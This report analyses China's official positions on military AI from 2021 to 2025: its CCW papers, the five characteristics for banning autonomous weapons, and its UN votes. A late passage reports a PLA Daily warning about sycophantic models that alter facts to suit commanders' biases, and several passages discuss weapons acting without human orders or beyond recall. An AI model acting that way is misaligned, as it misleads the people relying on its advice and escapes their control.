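# China's official positions on military applications of AI, 2021 to 2025

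## The forums, and what China had said before December 2021

China has stated its official positions on military AI mostly in papers and statements to United Nations bodies. Military AI here means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics to weapons. The central document is a December 2021 position paper, the first that China gave to a UN weapons conference on regulating military AI as a whole. By then, Chinese diplomats had worked for years on the narrower subject of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition of LAWS, and much of the argument over China's position is about that definition.

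### The convention and its consensus rule

Most of this diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that was concluded in Geneva in 1980 and took effect in December 1983. Its full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions on the *use* of weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, and the word "use" became important in 2018. The convention itself is mostly procedure. The bans and limits are in its annexed protocols, which cover land mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and others. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins.

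This design lets the parties deal with a new weapon without reopening the whole treaty. *Updating the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a short student brief from Old Dominion University, describes this as one of the CCW's great attractions. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. At the 2016 review conference, one of the two main committees was responsible for considering proposals for additional protocols.

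The ban on blinding laser weapons shows how long the process can take even when it succeeds. Sweden and Switzerland began pushing for a ban in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and published a study in 1993. The parties adopted the protocol in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998, six months after the twentieth state consented to it. The protocol bars states that accept it from using lasers designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone, but not from developing or building them. China named the protocol as a model in 2016 and pointed to it again in a working paper on autonomous weapons (China, 2022).

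The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if no delegation objects. Delegates also tend to treat every agreed paragraph as provisional until the whole text is settled. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, opens with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The rule's merit is that any text that passes has the support of the big military powers, but it also gives each of them a veto. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) blames the deadlock in many CCW discussions partly on states that exploit the consensus method. China defends consensus in other disarmament settings too. In a statement on nuclear disarmament, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for processes that uphold consensus and stay within existing disarmament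 bodies.

### What the expert group had produced

The CCW's parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017) records that they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. The group first met in November 2017. Despite its name, it is a meeting of national delegations and is open to every party. UN agencies, the ICRC and registered campaign groups also attend. Eighty-four states attended its April 2018 session.

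By 2021 its main product was a list of eleven guiding principles. In them the states affirmed that LAWS are subject to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. They also agreed that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that a weapon needs some human–machine interaction to comply with the law. They left open the type and degree of that interaction.

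The group developed its principles slowly. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, notes that the 2019 version added only one paragraph, on human–machine interaction, to the list the group had finished in 2018. The group did not settle the central term in the next two years. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the 2021 talks, Bruun reports that most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, meaning a requirement that people direct the weapon and be able to stop it. Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who kept the phrase out.

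### What binds a state and what does not

The eleven principles, like most of the documents in this field, are not law. A treaty, or a protocol to one, binds only the states that formally consent to it. A resolution of the UN General Assembly is a recommendation, so a state that votes for it takes on no legal duty. States vote on the draft in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, and then in the full Assembly, where no state has a veto. A lopsided vote shows what most states think and can help start treaty talks elsewhere.

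A voluntary declaration isn't legally binding either. Governments endorse it by putting their names to it, and those that later ignore it face political consequences. Examples include the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of 2023 and the documents from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. A document's category can depend on what it is called. Article 36 describes how France and Germany presented the GGE's guiding principles as a "political declaration", a name the principles had not been given in the CCW itself.

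International humanitarian law applies to military uses of AI regardless of which documents a state signs. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules.

### Who speaks for China

The Foreign Ministry handles these negotiations through its Department of Arms Control and posts the resulting papers on its website, as it did with its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ambassador for disarmament affairs presents them in Geneva. Li Song, who held that post in December 2021, submitted the paper, according to Zhao's report in the state newspaper China Daily, *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (2021). The Defence Ministry's spokespeople answer questions about the armed forces at regular press briefings.

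The Central Military Commission, under the leader of the Communist Party, commands China's armed forces, and neither ministry does. A paper from the diplomats is therefore evidence of what China tells other states, but only indirect evidence of what its military plans. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warned of possible "daylight" between the two. Kania's example was the Chinese military's own dictionary, which in 2011 defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That is a far wider class than the one China's diplomats have described in Geneva, though Kania acknowledged that military thinking had changed since 2011.

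### The papers of 2016 and 2018

In its 2016 *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference*, China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. It held that they could not make decisions about proportionality, and that their use would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. It also argued that these weapons would lower the threshold and cost of war, making wars more frequent. States already review new weapons for legality, but China considered this inadequate because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings aren't binding. To fill this gap in the law, it supported "a legally binding protocol" on the use of these weapons, and took the ban on blinding lasers as its model.

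No other passage in China's early papers goes as far, and this one came with conditions. China wanted states to agree first on a definition that would separate autonomy from automation and remote control, and offensive from defensive uses. It dismissed "meaningful human control", the phrase on which campaigners were basing their case, as too vague for this purpose. It also saw a use for the weapons in places contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical agents. In the meantime, it asked states only to be cautious in using them.

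The second paper, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, came out just before the GGE's April 2018 session. According to Kania, it no longer included support for a binding protocol. Instead, China asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede the development of AI. China also proposed defining LAWS by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

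A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the meeting of its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The announcement surprised observers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that seeks a ban, welcomed it the same day but added that China, when asked, had confirmed that its call was "limited to use only". Wareham (2018) wrote in *Report on Activities*, the coalition's record of the meeting, that the Chinese delegation did not support a ban on development or production. The coalition listed China, with an asterisk, among 26 states in favour of a ban.

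Sources differ on whether China wavered on a treaty that month. Kania saw a retreat in the paper. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, quotes an account in which China endorsed a binding instrument throughout. They can both be right if the paper merely left out the endorsement and the statement included it. Somebody first asked about the limit to use in 2018, but the limit was not new, because the 2016 paper had already mentioned a protocol on use.

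### A ban on use but not on development

The distinction drew criticism at once. Under a use-only ban, a state may design, build, train with and store the weapon. Only its own restraint would then keep it from using the weapon in wartime, when restraint is hardest. Other states, seeing the stockpile, have a reason to build their own. This was largely why the campaigners wanted states to outlaw development and production as well. Kania also pointed out that on 13 April, the day of the statement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest did not contradict the delegation's statement, which left room for such development.

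Kania conjectured that China might be deliberately keeping its own options open while putting pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose militaries have to worry more about public opinion. In the same article, Kania thought it unlikely that the Chinese military would deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture emphasizes central control and it is reluctant to trust even its own officers with much freedom.

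The distinction between use and development is more defensible than its critics usually grant. The blinding laser protocol does not ban development either, yet it is accepted as a genuine restriction, and the CCW is by its title a convention about use. AI development is also harder to restrict than laser development, because the software that lets a drone find and follow an object has many civilian buyers, and an inspector could not easily tell a forbidden research programme from a permitted one. Use at least leaves evidence, though it would also be difficult to prove that no human chose the target.

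A ban on use can also affect production. The Chinese company Norinco made about 22 units of the ZM-87, a portable laser intended mainly to blind people, and reportedly stopped in 2000 because of the protocol. This evidence is mixed, since production ended five years after the protocol was adopted and two years after it took effect. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons was also worthwhile but insufficient, because states kept large stocks for most of the century, until a 1993 convention banned making and holding them.

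The stronger complaint is about the use-only limit and the definition together. A ban on using a broad class of weapons would constrain armies considerably. But if the definition in China's April paper governs the ban it called for a few days later, the class is tiny, since few commanders would want a weapon they cannot switch off. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) discusses China's repeated support for a legal ban alongside an understanding of human–machine interaction with "many shades of grey". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how soldiers and robots work together, calls the criteria behind the 2018 position "technologically and logically implausible".

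Even so, China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to ask for negotiations on new law. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all explicitly rejected them at the April 2018 meeting. China's later wording was looser. After Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, China called for "necessary regulations" under "new international rules and norms developed through negotiations", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. In 2021, Bruun still counted China among the states that had recommended a binding instrument.

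### The Sixth Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2021, and the review conference that December was due to decide what should follow. The group met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed proceeding in stages. The conference would record the progress so far in a political declaration, and a new mandate would direct the group towards an "instrument" on these weapons.

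The proposal came as support was growing for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC had endorsed binding rules in May. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and many others wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and would accept a declaration only as a step towards one. The United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct and took the word "instrument" to imply a treaty. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration was premature. Russia held that existing law was sufficient and wanted the 2019 mandate renewed unchanged.

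The group's last session ended with agreement on a few paragraphs. The chair issued the rest as a summary on his own responsibility, which gave it much less weight. In SIPRI's chapter on the following year, Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and "a handful of other delegations", and singles out India and Cuba, but not China.

Diplomats agreed on a new mandate in informal talks, and the conference adopted it at its session of 13 to 17 December. Under the text published by UNODA, the group is to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. The mandate does not require the group to negotiate a treaty. The group got ten days of meetings for 2022, although most delegations had asked for fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, among them Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, expressed their frustration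 in a joint statement, which asked those who invoke a veto to do so "responsibly and seldom". Boulanin interprets the statement as a rebuke to Russia, which the sixteen did not name.

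## The December 2021 position paper

Li Song presented the position paper on 13 December 2021, the day the review conference opened. According to Xinhua (2021), China's state news agency, Li described it as the first paper of its kind under the CCW. The conference was arguing over autonomous weapons, but the paper covered military AI in general, from research to deployment and use. The English text that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published has fewer than a thousand words and does not contain the terms "lethal autonomous weapons", "ban" or "treaty".

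### What China asked of states

China arranged its requests under eight headings.

| Heading | What China asks of states | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Use military AI prudently, "especially major countries"; do not seek absolute military advantage; avoid miscalculation and escalation | "need to" |
| Military policy | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, while developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence | "shall never" |
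| Law and ethics | Make new weapons comply with international humanitarian law; try to reduce collateral casualties; follow national or regional ethical norms | "need to" |
| Technological security | Keep relevant weapons under human control; try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; secure the data | "must" |
| Research and development | Show more self-restraint; build in human–machine interaction over a weapon's whole life; hold humans responsible; train operators | "need to" |
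| Risk management | Regulate by level of risk; avoid premature use of dangerous technology; limit proliferation | "need to" |
| Rule-making | Talk with other states, companies and researchers; work towards a universal regime based on broad consensus | "need to" |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries govern AI; remove "man-made barriers" to technology | "need to" |

The English text uses "must" three times, always under technological security. The first and firmest demand is that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control", but China did not define which weapons are "relevant" or how much control is enough. The second requires states only to make efforts to ensure that people can suspend a weapon. The third concerns data.

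The other firm phrase, "shall never", concerns the purpose of a war, and few governments would admit to starting one for hegemony. Compliance with humanitarian law was already a duty. The main additions are therefore human control and the ability to suspend a weapon, which are important despite their brevity. In 2018 China had proposed to define LAWS partly as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A state that followed the suspension clause could not field such a weapon. In 2016 China had also dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague, but the position paper adopted "human control", a phrase that the United States and others were resisting in the GGE.

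The remaining requests are mostly exhortations. The most interesting is to "enhance self-restraint", because it applies to research and development, which China had left out of its 2018 call for a ban on use, though each state would judge its own restraint. China also recommended "tiered and categorized" regulation, meaning stricter rules for riskier uses, but did not list any tiers.

### The case for restraint by major powers

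China's argument begins with the balance of power. If one country gains an overwhelming lead in military AI, its rivals cannot rely on its good intentions. They have reason to rush their own systems into service, perhaps before testing them properly, and to assume the worst in a crisis. The countries with the most money and the best laboratories can choose whether to start an arms race, so restraint should begin with them. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), a comment in the state newspaper China Daily, said the paper aimed to prevent an arms race.

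This is a better argument for a broad paper than critics tend to notice. A country could gain a decisive lead through faster planning and better sensors without building any weapon that chooses its own targets, and a ban on LAWS would not prevent that. The request also applies to China's own forces, since China is a major country.

The word "absolute" weakens the principle, because a government can pursue a very large advantage and still deny that it wants an absolute one. China also tends to apply the principle to one rival. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority. The details, which include alliances in the Asia-Pacific and missiles deployed there, leave little doubt that the country is the United States.

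### Technology barriers and export controls

The eighth heading is about trade as well as war. China asked states to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security" and to ensure every country's right to technological progress and peaceful uses. Two months earlier, it had submitted a draft resolution on peaceful uses to the First Committee that called for removing undue restrictions on developing countries. On 10 December, three days before Li presented the paper, the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinese facial recognition company SenseTime over surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA.

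The dispute became much larger in September 2022, when the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the chips on which many companies trained large AI models. China argues against such controls on the grounds that AI is a general technology. In its view, the chip that trains a targeting system can also train a medical one, and a few supplier countries decide who may buy it. China has its own export control law and introduced new regulations in December 2024 on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, so it does not reject export controls in principle. In its discussion of risk management, the position paper also asks states to limit the proliferation of military AI, which would be hard without some controls.

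The dual-use argument also works against China, because its army buys from civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that research institutions with no well-documented defence links were winning military AI contracts. The study's sample was 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. State-owned companies still led. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report describes this "military-civil fusion" as a way to bring private breakthroughs into military systems.

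A seller therefore cannot assume that a chip bought by a Chinese university will stay in civilian use. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100, all from the military's National University of Defense Technology or seven universities with a history of defence research. Reuters could not tell whether the buyers had acquired the chips before the ban. It is less clear how much the controls hold back the military. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who runs a research centre at the defence university, said in 2024 that they had affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, says China already has enough domestic ones for every military purpose. If Nvidia is right, the controls mostly burden civilian users, as China complains.

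### What the critics found missing

Within weeks, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and criticised it for not mentioning restrictions on machines that choose and fire on targets. This charge is too strong, because the article quoted the passage on ethics but left out the paper's demand for human control. The criticism is still partly right, since China named no prohibited system, set no threshold for adequate control, and proposed no inspections, reports or other means of checking compliance. China also expressly accepted that states would go on "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence, and every state considers its own defence legitimate.

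*Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded that Beijing made the proposal to look like a responsible power. Megha Pardhi, an analyst quoted by The Next Web, suspected that the motive was fear that China could not catch up. Either may be true, but neither is a strong objection to the proposal, and a country that expects to lose an arms race has a real interest in preventing it.

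China's defenders can point out that the forum works by consensus, so a paper that opened with thresholds and inspections would probably have failed to win agreement. The GGE's guiding principles also leave the degree of human involvement open. It makes sense to agree on principles first and set specific thresholds later.

This defence is reasonable for a first paper, but the consensus rule alone cannot explain why China asked for less in 2021. The same rule applied at the previous review conference, in 2016, when China supported a legally binding protocol. And if principles were only the first step, later papers should be more specific.

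### How China restated its position

China's July 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons opens with a section on military AI, then turns to the narrower question of which weapons to prohibit. On military AI generally, the later texts repeat much of the earlier material and add little that a state could measure. Most of China's AI diplomacy in these years was about non-military subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' web page of official positions, lists seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025, and only one has a title about military matters.

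In the first of the seven, a paper on AI ethics, China (2022) recalled the position paper in one sentence and then turned to research laboratories and companies. It said governments should require them to practise "self-discipline", avoid using dangerous technologies prematurely and always keep AI under human control. The demand for control thus expanded to cover all AI, and the duty to meet it shifted towards developers. Two months after the American chip ban, China also objected more sharply to trade restrictions, opposing "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology.

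Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a forum on China's Belt and Road investment programme in October 2023. In its one sentence on armed forces, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. The initiative omits the 2021 position paper's line about absolute military advantage. Far more of the text concerns access to technology, including opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China also supported discussions at the UN on a new international institution to govern AI. The same week, China's Commerce Ministry condemned a new round of American restrictions as an "abuse of export controls", according to the state newspaper Global Times. China (2023) then had the initiative circulated at the UN as document A/78/565.

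The Defence Ministry addressed military AI on 30 November 2023, when a reporter asked about a possible agreement with the United States. Its spokesperson, Wu Qian, called on countries to seek consensus on the subject. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* includes his answer in Chinese and English. In the Chinese, Wu spoke of keeping the weapons under human control at all times. The English version has "absolute human control", which is a stronger commitment, and this difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single word in the translations.

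China's fullest restatement came in April 2025, in a submission that the General Assembly had invited from states in resolution 79/239. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) sets out five principles:

1. **Prudence and responsibility.** States, above all the major ones, should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or undermine others' legitimate security.
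2. **A people-centred approach.** Humans bear final responsibility, weapons stay under human control, and military AI respects human dignity and human rights.
3. **AI for good.** Military AI should help maintain peace and comply with humanitarian law.
4. **Agile governance.** States should assess risks early, train personnel and limit proliferation, without hindering innovation.
5. **Multilateralism.** The UN should play its "due role", and rules should come from broad participation.

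China also proposed a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, adapted from the 2023 initiative. This is the closest any of these general texts comes to a procedure, though China did not say who would do the testing. The submission omits some of the more demanding language of 2021. It repeats that weapons must be under human control but leaves out the ability to suspend them at any time. It also omits the requests for self-restraint in research and for limits on the military use of data. The complaint about man-made barriers is missing as well, although China restored it seven months later in the arms control white paper.

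In the white paper, China said the reason for human control was "to prevent unauthorized actions". Armies have their own interest in this, since a weapon that acts without orders endangers its commanders as well as civilians. China also declared that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but said in the same sentence that it would keep modernizing its forces with AI, in line with global military trends and its own security needs. In the passage on outer space, China called a negotiated, legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution" and cited the draft treaty that it and Russia first submitted in 2008. For military AI, by contrast, it asked for a governance framework and broad consensus.

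By March 2026 the emphasis was on American conduct. Jiang Bin of the Defence Ministry was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang objected to giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" and to letting AI excessively influence decisions about war. His language was plainer than the diplomats', but he did not explain how much influence would be excessive.

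### Restraint and "intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, calls its current modernization "intelligentization". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes this as the third stage of modernization. The PLA first acquired modern machinery, then networks and data, and now wants AI to analyse the data and speed up decisions. One of the PLA's main operational concepts is to use AI to find and strike the weak points in an enemy's military systems.

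Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large part of them by hand. The PLA wanted software to support targeting, systems to track American ships and submarines, and tools for making deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many contracts were small and ran for three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The set contains no classified documents or major weapons, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered the product.

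Reuters found a similar pattern in tenders and patents, about two dozen of which concerned drones that would recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Researchers at Beihang University were using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small aircraft. Reuters could not establish how many of these products exist. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command.

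The finished equipment looks more modest. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) examined what Chinese companies advertised in 2024 and judged many of the AI features aspirational. Unmanned systems in development generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or provide extensive inputs, so they were under human control at least partly because they could not yet operate without it. The political direction has not changed since. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies".

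None of this violates the position paper as written, which is largely the critics' point. China reserved the right to develop advanced weapons and is developing them, much as the United States is. The paper's calls for self-restraint and for avoiding premature use are harder to reconcile with China's record, because it is difficult to find any project that China slowed or dropped in response to them. The suspension clause is the one most likely to be difficult to follow. In the weeks around the paper's release, CNA's newsletter summarized an article on the PLA's own website that called for drones at sea that could act independently after losing contact with other forces. Nobody can suspend a drone that is out of contact unless its designers have programmed it to stop. The article was part of a professional debate, not an order, but it shows why honouring the clause would be a military disadvantage,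 because an enemy will try to jam the link.

Articles in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, provide better evidence of commitment to human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000of them and found that the number explicitly leaving the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew somewhat more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim counted key phrases rather than interpreting each article, and treats the result as a sign of what the institution is committed to saying in public. The counts cannot show what officers believe or how they would behave in a war.

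The harder problem is whether a commander with final authority would exercise it. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim adds that the purges have removed experienced commanders. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. A less experienced officer with seconds to decide will find it harder to reject what the software recommends. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PLA Daily warned of a related danger: models that alter the facts to suit their users' biases. A commander who approves a strike on such advice has still made the final decision, and the position paper contains no standard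 by which this would count as a loss of human control.

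## Which autonomous weapons China would ban, and how it has voted

The position paper did not name any weapon that should be banned. Seven months later, China described one in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a three-page submission to the GGE's July session. The working paper proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Whether this is a serious ban depends on what makes a weapon "unacceptable".

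### Lethal payloads and the kill chain

China began by trying to limit the group's discussion to autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. It argued that a broader discussion would bring more disagreement and make any result less likely, because the CCW does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons and much of the technology also has civilian uses. It also wanted the group to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people.

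China divided the kill chain, the sequence of steps that ends in an attack, into observation, orientation, decision and action. Its main argument was that autonomy at some of these steps "may not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects". If a drone flies itself but only gathers intelligence, for example, its autonomy raises no humanitarian concern. China concluded that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

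The premise holds for software that finds vehicles in a video feed, which leaves the decision to the officer watching the feed. But the dispute is mostly about weapons that also decide and act, and the argument does not show that these are safe. The steps before the decision can also cause harm, because an officer who trusts software that mislabels a bus as a troop carrier will attack the bus. The conclusion also rejects a position that few delegations held. *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2022) reported from the July session that the vast majority of participating states favoured a two-tier approach, as China did.

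### The five characteristics

In 2018 China had offered five characteristics as a definition of LAWS. In 2022 it used five to pick out the unacceptable weapons, and left the definition of LAWS for further discussion:

1. Lethality: the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: humans do not intervene or exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
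4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what humans expect.

China introduced the list of characteristics with the phrase "should include but not limited to", but in the next paragraph it reserved the prohibition for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The first phrase appears to let states add to the list. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban, because weapons without it would no longer be covered. A longer list would widen the ban only if some of the characteristics were enough by themselves.

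China's delegates removed most of the doubt in July 2022. According to Acheson, Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that it saw no problem with including lethality, because the five features must be taken together and nobody could single one out. The reply makes sense as an assurance that lethality alone does not make a weapon unacceptable, but it does not address Canada's concern. If all five features are necessary, a weapon without a lethal payload is outside the ban whatever else it does.

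The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako, calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow" and finds that China kept it through the GGE's 2025 sessions. The best defence of that line is that the ban is only half of China's proposal. The other half requires acceptable weapons always to be under human control, which China took to mean that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with humanitarian law. This requirement would exclude many more weapons than the ban does. But China left enforcement of it to each government, which would choose "specific measures and implementation mechanism" to suit its national situation.

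### Three test cases

Three hypothetical weapons illustrate how China distinguishes between autonomous weapons. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It chooses the target itself, but its operator can recall it. The second is a swarm of armed drones that attacks only radars and that nobody can recall after launch. The third has all five characteristics.

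| | Recallable loitering munition | Radar-hunting swarm | Weapon with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills indiscriminately | No | No | Yes |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
| Unacceptable to China? | No | No | Yes |
| Acceptable to China? | Yes, if it complies with humanitarian law | No, because nobody can suspend it | No |

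China's proposed ban would not cover the munition, although no human approves the target. Its operator has control in that they can call off the attack, but this may mean little if they are supervising dozens of munitions with a few seconds for each. The Lieber Institute commentary argues more generally that China's framing fits a supervisor's power to intervene better than it fits a rule that a person must approve each strike.

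China proposed two categories, unacceptable and acceptable, but wrote separate conditions for each, so a weapon can fall into neither. For example, a swarm that attacks radars would not be unacceptable if it discriminates between targets and does not evolve, but it would not be acceptable either if nobody can suspend it. Such a swarm is plausible, since armies have used missiles that home in on radar signals for decades. China's wish to treat weapons against equipment separately suggests that it might tolerate the swarm, but its insistence that humans be able to suspend a weapon suggests that it might not.

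The third weapon is clearly unacceptable, but it is already unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that kills regardless of its targets can only make indiscriminate attacks. Because of the fourth characteristic, China's proposed ban would cover only weapons that Chinese forces could not lawfully use today.

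A ban could be useful because a specific treaty is harder to dispute than a general principle and could stop states from building or selling such weapons before anyone uses them. China asked only for "a legal instrument to prohibit such weapons systems", modeled on the blinding laser protocol, which does not prohibit development. China also acknowledged that autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria.

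### Broader bans, and no new law at all

Austria and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also want two tiers, but they would ban many more systems. At the July 2022 session, the coalition asked states to ban both systems that people cannot meaningfully control and all systems designed to target humans. States would regulate the rest by treaty, limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed something in between. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", and regulate "other lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy".

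China's regulated group covers "other" lethal autonomous weapons, so it automatically includes any that escape the ban. The radar swarm would probably belong there if commanders launched it with a clear mission. The coalition would ask whether limits on the swarm's area and flight time gave those commanders enough control. It would ban the loitering munition if its makers had designed it to hunt people, even if operators could always recall it. China and the coalition therefore disagree about what counts as control. China's test is whether someone can stop the weapon, while the coalition also wants people to have decided in advance what it may attack, where and for how long.

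Other states consider new law unnecessary. Russia repeated this view at the UN General Assembly First Committee's *28th meeting* (2023) and added that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. Türkiye argued that inherently indiscriminate weapons are already illegal and that a treaty without an agreed definition would be open to abuse. The United Kingdom made a similar argument about existing law in 2022 and preferred a manual on applying it.

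China rejects this view in principle, since it supports a binding instrument. In practice the two positions are closer, because Türkiye's argument already covers the only class of weapons China would ban. China goes further than existing law mainly by demanding that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Humanitarian law requires attackers to cancel a strike in some circumstances, but it does not expressly require every weapon to be recallable. If China moved that demand from national policy into a treaty, its proposal would be one of the stricter ones.

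### Three abstentions

Austria submitted the first General Assembly resolution on LAWS in October 2023, and others followed in 2024 and 2025. China abstained every time, according to the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
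|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | In favour | Against |
| 79/62 (2024) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | In favour | Against |
| 80/57 (2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained | Against | Against |

The abstainers are a politically mixed group, which in 2024 included Poland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states as well as China, India and Israel. The only large change in the table is in the American vote. China's vote stayed the same, but by 2025 China was the least hostile of the three big military powers.

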